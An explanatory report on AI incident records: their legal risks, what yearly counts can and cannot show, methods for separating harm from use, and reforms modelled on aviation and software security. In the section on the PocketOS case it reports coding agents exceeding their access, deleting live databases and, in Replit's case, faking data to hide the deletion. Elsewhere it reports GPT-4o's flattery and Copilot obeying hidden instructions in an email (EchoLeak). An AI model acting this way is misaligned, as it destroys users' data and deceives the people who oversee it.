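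Careful wording reduces the risk of a defamation claim, but "allegedly" protects a writer less than many people assume. In England, and generally in the United States, a person who repeats someone else's defamatory allegation can be liable for it. Both countries give more protection to fair and accurate accounts of court proceedings, so an editor at the AI Incident Database is safer describing what a lawsuit alleges, with a link to the court filing, than adding "allegedly" to a claim from an anonymous post. Describing the evidence is also safer than guessing what explains it. One of Retraction Watch's lists covers papers "with evidence of ChatGPT writing", which is easier to defend than saying ChatGPT wrote them.

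Showing sources also helps in court. In 2023 Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, sued the university and the three academics behind the blog Data Colada for $25 million. The bloggers had published evidence that data in several of Gino's papers were fake. A year later a judge dismissed the claims against them, largely because they had shown readers the evidence and presented their conclusions as their own interpretation of it. By then other academics had raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' defence. Retraction Watch reported that Gino's claims against Harvard had also failed by November 2026.

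Privacy claims are harder to answer with evidence, because the information may be true. In the European Union, people can ask a website to erase personal data about them, or ask a search engine to stop showing a page in results for their name. The law makes exceptions for journalism and freedom of expression, but these vary between countries and may not clearly cover a database. Editors can avoid some disputes by leaving out names that readers don't need, as the AI Incident Database usually does with victims. This is harder when the record is about the conduct of a company or public official.

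Few people who keep small records can count on raising $300,000 from strangers. A host institution may provide lawyers or insurance, and some lawyers defend publishers for free. Many American states also let judges quickly dismiss weak lawsuits over public criticism, and often make the losing claimant pay the costs. Without such help, an editor who receives a threatening letter may delete an accurate entry because keeping it isn't worth the risk. Unless the editor publishes a list of deletions, readers may never know the entry existed.

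## What can the records show about harm from AI?

Yearly totals from an AI incident database would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, even if the database had no errors or deletions. People often read the totals as if they did. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI, lists the rise in incidents among its main findings on responsible AI. The AI Incident Database had recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

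Stanford HAI cautions that the database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events, and that its totals for past years keep changing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series from an earlier edition, repeats the warning about changing totals.

The same Stanford chapter includes a survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers only failures that managers know about and will admit to, so it doesn't settle the question either.

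### Why counts rise

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things that can change separately:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations people have with a chatbot. Here is an invented example.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
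| Harmful conversations per million | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful conversations in total | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 2% | 3% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 |

The count triples, although the total harm only doubles and each conversation is half as risky as before. The count would also have risen from 20 to 60 if journalists had covered 6% of cases instead of 2% and nothing else had changed. Someone who sees only the last row cannot tell which of these happened.

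*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure incidents per unit of use for generative AI as a whole, much as road safety statisticians measure deaths per mile driven. It combined entries from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about abuse of their products, then divided the result by an index of users, messages, computation and business spending. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025.

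That fall doesn't prove that AI became safer. The researchers suspect that journalists increasingly ignore routine AI failures, which would make the ratio fall even if the risk per use stayed the same. In their only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew nearly as fast as its users' messages between 2024 and 2025, and the ratio between them fell by just an eighth. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. Trout also works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the answer.

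### Where harms drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm, such as an algorithm wrongly refusing people loans, must pass through before it appears in a public database.

1. Detection: somebody has to be able to notice the harm. An applicant may never learn that the bank accepted similar people.
2. Attribution: somebody has to recognise that AI was responsible, and not a strict bank manager.
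3. Recording: somebody has to write down what happened, and the document has to survive.
4. Disclosure: the document has to reach a person who will report it.
5. Capture: the database's contributors or software have to find that report.
6. Scope: the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

The losses multiply. If 70% of harms passed each stage, only about 12% would reach the database.

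The harms most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, with victims who speak English and can attract attention. A fatal crash involving a driverless car is very likely to be recorded, because a regulator investigates and reporters cover it. Cases of algorithmic bias have a moderate chance if somebody takes them to court. As an example of a harm that goes unrecorded, Mengesha and colleagues give a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

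This affects rankings of harm as well as totals. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classifies 316 of its 1,331 incidents involving children as sexualisation and 79 as addiction or compulsive use, but warns against concluding that sexualisation is four times as common. When fake nude pictures circulate in a school, parents complain and the police may investigate, but when a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is rarely a single event for a journalist to report.

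The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public concern. One of the AI Incident Database's most prolific contributors, interviewed for *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

Stable biases do less damage to comparisons over time. If a database always recorded 2% of harms, its count would double when harm doubled. Mengesha and colleagues rely partly on this stability when they compare one year with the next, but they also estimate exposure separately.

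### A method for separating harm from use

Their method begins with a precise question, which they call SORT after its four parts: subject, opportunity for harm, risk event and timeframe. For driverless cars, an analyst might ask how many crashes with injury or property damage (the risk event) automated vehicles (the subject) have per million miles on US public roads (the opportunity) in a calendar year (the timeframe). Changing any part changes the answer, so the analyst has to define all four before counting.

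The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence.

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports |
| 2 | A combination of partial or indirect sources |
| 3 | A range that experts consider plausible |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst gives no estimate |

An analyst should abstain if the experts cannot agree or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

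Dividing harm by exposure shows whether each use has become more or less harmful. Combined with the trend in exposure, that gives four classes.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A question goes into a fifth class, "unclassifiable", when the evidence cannot establish any of the trends. Because the estimates are rough, the researchers' software also draws many random values around each one and uses the results to give every class a percentage. None of the classes describes the amount of harm. Even when a question is classed as "mitigating", total harm grows if use rises faster than the harm per use falls.

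### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which people in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

They first had a language model search the AI Incident Database. The model found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. It estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Taken literally, these estimates imply that harm increased at least five-thousandfold in a year.

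Two of the 12 entries account for nearly all of that increase. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other is based on an assessment of chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. So the database's estimated total jumped because two organisations had published information about large numbers of conversations. The OpenAI figure may not be a count of harm, since a user who mentions suicide may get a good answer.

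The researchers' software is supposed to give no result when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. They still mention that the database figures point in the same direction as their main estimate, but this agreement adds very little support to it.

They built the main estimate from other sources, in three steps:

- They took ChatGPT's published user numbers, kept the roughly 18% of users who are in the United States, and scaled up to include other companies' chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
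- OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to every chatbot.
- From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For a week in December 2025, this gives 243 million × 0.15%, or about 365,000 conversations. Of these, 8%, or about 29,000, went badly. The yearly totals are below.

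| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. Their software assigned 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating.

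The direction is plausible, but the totals could be far too high. OpenAI's tests used conversations the company called challenging, and a model that fails 60% of those may do better in ordinary ones. The evidence of improvement also comes almost entirely from OpenAI's account of its own newer models, and the researchers extended that improvement to all its competitors. Google had not published comparable figures by May 2026. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to services such as Character.AI that let users talk to invented characters. The risk to teenagers could have grown even if the average risk fell.

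Yearly totals also don't show changes within each year. The same arithmetic gives about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024, slightly more than in December 2025. On these figures, harm rose steeply until the summer of 2025 and then fell back to about where it had started. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal like this within a period.

### Crashes, wrongful arrests and scams

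The method works better for driverless cars because American law requires companies to report certain crashes. The national road safety regulator received 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 reported crashes per million miles to 5.4. They assign a 91% probability to the harm being "mitigating".

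The mileage is the least reliable part of this calculation. For 2025, the researchers estimated it from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and the average of two very different estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. If the true share were 68%, the cars would have driven only about 137 million miles in 2025, and the rate would be roughly 7.5, still an improvement on 2024.

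The researchers could not classify wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches. Nobody publishes a full count of the searches that state and local police run, so there is no good figure for exposure. They also could not classify deepfake investment scams. The AI Incident Database had 21 matching entries for 2025, and the language model's estimate of the number of victims ranged from 23 to 970,166.

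Public incident databases do not contain figures on how much AI systems are used, so *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting them from the organisations that run the systems. A police force, for example, knows how many faces it has searched for, even if it has never disclosed the number.

### Estimating what two databases both missed

Capture-recapture, the method that researchers used to estimate how many police killings were missing from official and unofficial lists, might seem to offer a way round the gaps. Suppose one AI database has 200 incidents of some kind, another has 150, and 75 of these are in both. The second database has 37.5% of the first one's incidents so, by the reasoning used for police killings, its 150 incidents are 37.5% of the true total:

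200 × 150 ÷ 75 = 400

The two databases together hold 275 different incidents, so about 125 would be missing from both.

Now suppose that 1,000 such incidents happened but the press, on which both databases rely, covered only 400. If one database contains 200 of the 400 and the other 150, chosen independently, they will again share about 75, and the formula will again give 400. This is a good estimate of how many incidents reached the news, but it leaves out the 600 that did not. In practice, both databases are also more likely to include the most famous cases. If that raised the overlap to 120, the estimate would drop to 250.

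Poor matching pushes the estimate the other way. If researchers miss that two entries describe the same event, the overlap looks too small and the total too large. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that existing records include 62% to 81% of migrant deaths on the route, but warns of a similar problem. The compilers may have noted only the first few sources to report each event, which would make the sources seem to overlap less than they did.

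Missing cases can also distort comparisons between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looked at ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. In the recorded cases, the yearly rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for those sent to the Gulf and 0.38 for those who were not, a difference of 50%. Including an estimate of the missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, a difference of about 73%. A comparison of two AI companies could be distorted in the same way if journalists watch one more closely.

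The method would need a second list that did not come from the press, such as insurance claims or hospital records. Complaints on social media are only partly independent of the press, because journalists find stories there.

### Precedents and minimum counts

One well-sourced entry is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. A hospital considering software to predict sepsis can find Incident 123 in the AI Incident Database, about an algorithm that made far more errors in a real hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could adjust the model themselves, so the next buyer knows to ask about those adjustments. Richards and colleagues also mention an undergraduate machine learning course that used the database. Its students gained a better understanding of AI harm and a stronger sense of urgency about it.

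The record of a past incident often contains little about its cause. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes that involved the same autonomous vehicle and caused similar harm. In one the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other it misread a stop sign. An engineer would need to fix different faults, but the crashes might look identical in a short news report. Richards and colleagues found one case in which a researcher had been able to draw 24 detailed sources of risk from public documents about a fatal crash, because official investigators had published their reports.

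Records can also establish a minimum number of harms. By the end of 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had documented ten wrongful arrests in eight US states after facial-recognition errors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If each case is real and none was counted twice, the true number is at least ten, however biased the press may be. A city council deciding whether to let its police use the technology can rely on that minimum. The chatbot estimate of 10,014 is not a minimum, because it depends on a language model's guess about what two general articles imply.

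### Who responds after a failure

News reports often describe what people did after an incident better than they explain what went wrong inside the software. Richards and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to study what people did. They took all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held in March 2025, sorted the incidents by who had been harmed, and closely read the 48 to which editors had attached an official response.

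Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but 97% did not meet the database's definition, which requires a public statement from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others quoted a company's answer to a journalist, which often blamed a customer or supplier. Only five were official responses that a company had volunteered. Microsoft, for instance, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016. The companies promised to learn from their failures, but none explained what it had learned or would do differently.

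Incidents were more likely to have responses when nobody could identify either the system's developer or its deployer than when the same organisation had been both. Incidents with the same developer and deployer made up about 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Those with neither identified made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the database collected 21 responses, which describe parents organising, the school promising to educate students and the police struggling to investigate without the images.

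Richards and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that being able to identify the responsible party does not lead to more accountability. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, any response must come from someone else, so the 29% partly reflects how editors used the tag. Their finding that official responses are rare and shallow is better supported, though companies may have responded in places where the editors did not look.

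Popchanovska and colleagues used language models to study responses on a much larger scale. They started with MIT's list of ways to reduce AI risk and found that it left out much of what people do after a failure. They added categories for lawsuits and regulatory action, restrictions on the system, financial measures, and denial. These made up 37% to 42% of the responses they labelled, depending on the database.

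The figures describe what the press reported, and they include companies' promises, whether or not the companies kept them. The researchers also used only one article for each entry. An article from the first week could not mention a settlement two years later, so slow responses are probably more common than the figures suggest.

### What companies tell investors

Incident records become more useful when researchers compare them with documents from another source. *Whose Risks Count?* compared AI incidents with the filings that US-listed companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. These filings must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company can be sued if its filings are misleading.

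The researchers combined three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had developed or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a filing from before the event and one from after it, so they could check whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk.

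| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed before the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Not disclosed before the incident | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned investors about that type of risk in filings before and after the incident. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a type of risk that neither filing mentioned.

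Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers say this is because a faulty product can cost a company money, whereas damage to public debate usually does not. That seems likely, but they did not measure the costs.

The overall disclosure rate of 50% depends on which incidents reach the databases. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, so if newspapers covered more Tesla crashes, the rate would rise even if no company changed its behaviour. The contrast between types of harm is harder to explain this way, because it also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned in advance of the risk behind 66% of its system failures but none of its harms to society.

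A general sentence about errors in a company's AI could also count as disclosure of a particular failure, so meaningful warnings were probably rarer than the table suggests. Private companies are missing, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Companies told investors that the incident itself had happened, not just that something like it might, in only 33 of the 1,901 cases.

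## What could AI incident reporting adopt from aviation and software security?

If companies rarely tell even their investors about AI incidents, the people who keep public records can expect to learn less. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. The case got far more publicity than most, but its public records still lack most of what an engineer would want to know.

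The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, using a token (a password for programs) it had found in an unrelated file. The command also deleted the backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident publicly, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The disruption lasted about 30 hours.

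### What the records contain today

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the date, the companies involved and a short description, with three press articles attached. It mentions that Railway helped recover the data. It has no logs and describes the companies' roles as "alleged".

The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is worse. It reports "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery, perhaps because the monitor stops collecting articles after four days. It also lists real estate among the affected industries, presumably because a language model misclassified the word "rental".

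Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly, the volume was deleted immediately. Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

This danger was already public. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *Postgress volume lost*, another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. An employee replied that deletion by that route was immediate and permanent, as the documentation warned. An AI incident database would probably have rejected the case because it is unclear whether an AI agent was involved, but a record of hazards could have included it.

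Other agents had done similar damage. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything, then made up data to hide it, according to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs online courses. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes the data as lost, but TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. Anyone using the monitor's summaries to add up lost data would therefore include at least two losses that were later reversed.

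### What the companies know

Ezell and colleagues list the information investigators need to explain an AI agent's failure. The table applies their list to PocketOS. The middle column is an inference from each company's role.

| Information | Who probably has it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | PocketOS, Cursor | Whether anyone had forbidden it to delete things |
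| The agent's written reasoning and each action, with times | Cursor, Anthropic | Whether it mistook the live volume for a test copy |
| Exact versions of the model and agent, and their settings | Anthropic, Cursor | Whether other failures involved the same system |
| Logs of recent changes | Anthropic, Cursor | Whether an update had introduced the problem |
| Deployment context, including the token's permissions | PocketOS, Railway | Why the agent was able to reach live data |
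| Backups and recovery | Railway, PocketOS | How much data was lost for good |

The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute. The agent wrote the "confession" that made headlines after it had made the deletion, and Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes before it acts doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

The logs may not last long either. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. It had agreed with some business customers to store nothing. The AI Incident Database's editors took more than three months to add the case of Summer Yue's deleted emails, and logs kept for only 30 days would have been gone by then.

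Companies don't detect every incident themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A useful record would therefore combine logs with users' complaints. Companies also hold most of these complaints. In a European poll, 81% of consumers with a faulty product complained to the seller and only 10% to a public authority.

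A chronicler can ask for this information but can't compel anyone to give it. The AI reporting laws in the EU, California and New York probably didn't cover the PocketOS incident, since nobody was hurt and Railway recovered the data. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from Anthropic when it checks compliance with the AI Act, but it doesn't have to share them. If PocketOS sued, a court could order all three suppliers to produce their logs, but Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that manufacturers have often kept evidence of defects secret through court orders and confidential settlements.

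The full logs might contain the rental firms' customer data, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted extracts in incident reports and giving complete logs only to investigators.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An incident record that names only "GPT-4o" or "Grok" doesn't identify the system that failed, because an AI product can change overnight under the same name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it excessively flattering. The following month, an edit to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Aircraft also change while keeping the same registration, but engineers record the changes.

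Researchers can usually reproduce a software flaw, and the fabricated SQLite reports were exposed when Afek Berger couldn't reproduce the flaws they described. The same test wouldn't disprove a report about an AI agent, because an agent may do different things when given the same task twice. This point comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, that draws on three workshops. If a hundred fresh copies of the Cursor agent left the database alone, that would show only that the deletion was rare.

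Harm from AI can also be spread too thinly for anyone to investigate. A chatbot that flatters millions of people may lead some of them into bad decisions, but there is no single event to examine, as there is after a plane crash, and many of those people will never connect their decision with the chatbot.

Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, add that AI failures tend to depend on the particular system and its setting, whereas accidents in older industries often come from a faulty part that many machines share. The difference seems smaller now that thousands of products use the same few models. But a fault in a shared model may still cause harm only in products that connect the model to a badly protected database.

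The comparison with software works better for the ordinary code around a model. Anyone who sent Railway's delete command would have got the same result, so Railway could fix the problem for every customer at once. Some AI flaws already have CVE identifiers. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an attacker extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues say the public notices don't explain exactly why the assistant obeyed the email.

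### Shared identifiers

AI incident databases could adopt a shared numbering scheme, in which any of several authorised bodies could give an incident a number and every other database would cite it. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) told a NIST workshop that AI could learn from software security's unique identifiers and standard vocabulary. Researchers have had to match entries in the main AI databases by their article links, and a common number would have spared them much of that work.

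Incidents are harder to number than flaws. A flaw is in a particular piece of code, but Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems how to decide when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. Two bodies could easily give the same event different numbers, though they could merge them later, as the AI Incident Database already does with its own. People may also take a number as proof that an incident happened, as the fake SQLite flaws show. Readers would have to understand that the number only identifies a reported event.

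Turri also suggests registering AI systems before anything goes wrong and linking incident reports to the register. Some governments already publish registers that describe a system's purpose, inputs and outputs, and who is responsible for it. Such a register would be the closest equivalent to aircraft registration, if someone updated the entry with each new version. It would probably miss a coding agent at a small private company.

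### Linked specialist databases

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor argued that AI has too many uses for any one organisation to understand all its failures. He proposed many databases, run by different organisations for different purposes, that share their data. He counted organisations that already do related work, including about 23 in incident reporting, 19 that share security information within an industry and nine in online or child safety. His categories add up to more than 100 organisations.

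Aviation offers some evidence that combining reports from several sources can work. The US aviation regulator's records include an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%, according to Wei and Heim.

Specialists may also recognise failures that a general database would miss. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes that India collect reports of AI failures in phone networks through an existing government body. If an AI system gradually reduced call quality in one region, telecoms engineers would be more likely to notice than a volunteer who reads the news.

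But dividing the work can leave people unsure where to report an incident. American companies face at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, from 22 agencies, and some overlap. One participant in NIST's workshops didn't know where to report a model's behaviour rather than a security flaw. PocketOS might reasonably have reported its incident to a security database, an AI database or neither.

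A single office that receives AI incident reports and passes each one to the right agency would help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for reports of pollution, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a federated framework, in which government, industry and non-profits would use one reporting standard, after finding that medical reporting had become fragmented without such a framework. Either arrangement needs permanent staff, whereas the AI Incident Database relies mostly on one editor.

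### Confidential reports from staff

Turri proposes a channel for engineers and whistleblowers to report AI failures anonymously. The channel would be modeled on NASA's aviation scheme, which publishes reports without identifying details and has received more than two million since 1975.

Voluntary reports would be most useful for near misses, which journalists rarely hear about. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures are at all similar, a record built from news stories leaves out most of the useful warnings.

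The American railways tried to copy NASA's aviation reporting scheme, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies may be just as reluctant, since they compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run such a programme. Their engineers also lack a pilot's main incentive to report, because they have no licence to protect.

Legislators could offer other protection, such as keeping the reports out of lawsuits. In one survey, 72% of doctors said this would make them more likely to report. Legislators could also let employees report without their employer's consent, so that the scheme wouldn't depend on companies joining. Even then, a manager of a six-person team might recognise who wrote a report about an unusual failure.

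AI agents could file reports too, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests, because they may see consequences that their developers can't. The proposal includes filters against floods of worthless reports. After the SQLite affair, those filters would have to be in place before agents started filing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a more limited arrangement, in which the forum, an industry body, runs channels for sharing information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum warns governments not to let this sharing trigger reporting duties by accident. The concern is fair because companies might then share less, but a public record can't include information that is shared only in secret.

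### Publishing what companies must report

An authority that receives mandatory reports could publish each one after removing personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues recommend at least partial release, because otherwise only a few officials can check a company's account. Turri proposes a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate.

There is good evidence that legal requirements produce reports. Manufacturers file about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug and device regulator's system, because the law requires them to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that the burden of mandatory reporting can be modest, since companies have to report only when something goes wrong and regulators can ask for less about minor events. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) also favours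 mandatory reporting, because many risks appear only after release. Neither argument settles how much of the reports the public should see.

Publication could make the reports worse. Companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records, and their lawyers may remove anything useful. When rules on vehicle defects were vague, some American carmakers denied that defects existed or answered the regulator in confusing language. A detailed report could also help attackers if the company hasn't yet fixed the flaw.

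Publishing in stages would deal with some of this. The authority could release a short notice first and the technical details after a fix. The European Commission's reporting forms already fit such a schedule, with a likely cause due at first and the definite one in a final report. Staging would also address the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short deadlines don't allow thorough analysis. Clear definitions would help prevent evasion. When some US states closed a loophole that had let companies hide certain data breaches, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

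None of this would have helped with PocketOS unless the law also covered less serious incidents, because otherwise nobody would have had to file a report for the authority to publish.

### An investigation board

CSET proposes a board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. It would need legal powers to preserve logs, question staff and test the system involved. It would publish its findings and leave punishment to others. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has no regulatory power, and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate. The NTSB also lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations.

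This proposal would do the most to explain why failures happen, just as the official report supplied an explanation of the Azerbaijan Airlines crash for Simon Hradecky's account.

But an AI board might often fail to find the cause. Even with full access to GPT-4o, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each apparently harmless, "may have played a part" in the flattery. Ezell and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the expertise. A board could borrow experts and use secure access at the developer's offices. British and American government institutes had a comparable arrangement when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The board would still have to choose a few cases a year, and it probably wouldn't choose a deletion that the host reversed.

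The US government's plans are more modest. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026) described two projects that NIST intended to start. One would update guidance on responding to cyberattacks against AI systems. The other would recommend how to respond when people misuse AI or it malfunctions, particularly where national security or public safety is at risk. Both concern what organisations should do during an incident, and neither would create an investigator or a public record.

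### Public money for the records

Governments could pay for AI incident records, as the United States pays for CVE. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), Robusto, who works for the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to create a voluntary national reporting hub. McGregor argues that paying would serve governments' own interests, because they use a great deal of AI and need to know how it fails.

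A new hub might duplicate the AI Incident Database and draw contributors away from it. Funding existing databases would probably be cheaper and would keep their old records in use. A grant could pay for a second editor, a faster search for follow-up articles and a regular accuracy audit.

A government that funds the database might cut the grant after an embarrassing entry about its police or welfare system, or let the funding lapse, as nearly happened to CVE in 2025. Several governments could share the cost under contracts that give them no say over entries. Making the database free to download would let someone else continue it if the money stopped. These safeguards would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a copied database would still need an editor.

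### The same deletion under each proposal

The table shows what each reform could add to the record of the PocketOS deletion.

| Reform | What a chronicle could add | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Date, companies, press accounts, recovery | Logs, exact versions, cause |
| Shared identifiers | A reliable link between all records of the event | Any new facts about it |
| Linked databases | Railway's deletion rule as a known hazard, with the customer's loss of 13 April | The agent's reasoning |
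| Confidential reports | Similar near misses that staff at Cursor or Anthropic had seen | Names, and proof that outsiders can check |
| Published mandatory reports | Model version, deployment context and the company's view of the cause, if the law covered such cases | Anything the company left out |
| Investigation board | A tested explanation, based on logs from all four companies | Possibly everything, if the board declined the case |
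| Public money | Faster updates and corrections by paid editors | Private logs |

Anyone could improve the record of Incident 1469, without any reform, by submitting a missing report. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the new 48-hour delay on 1 May, a week after the deletion, and linked to the company's longer explanation. That explanation is the best public evidence of why the command took effect so quickly, but it isn't among the three reports attached to the incident.
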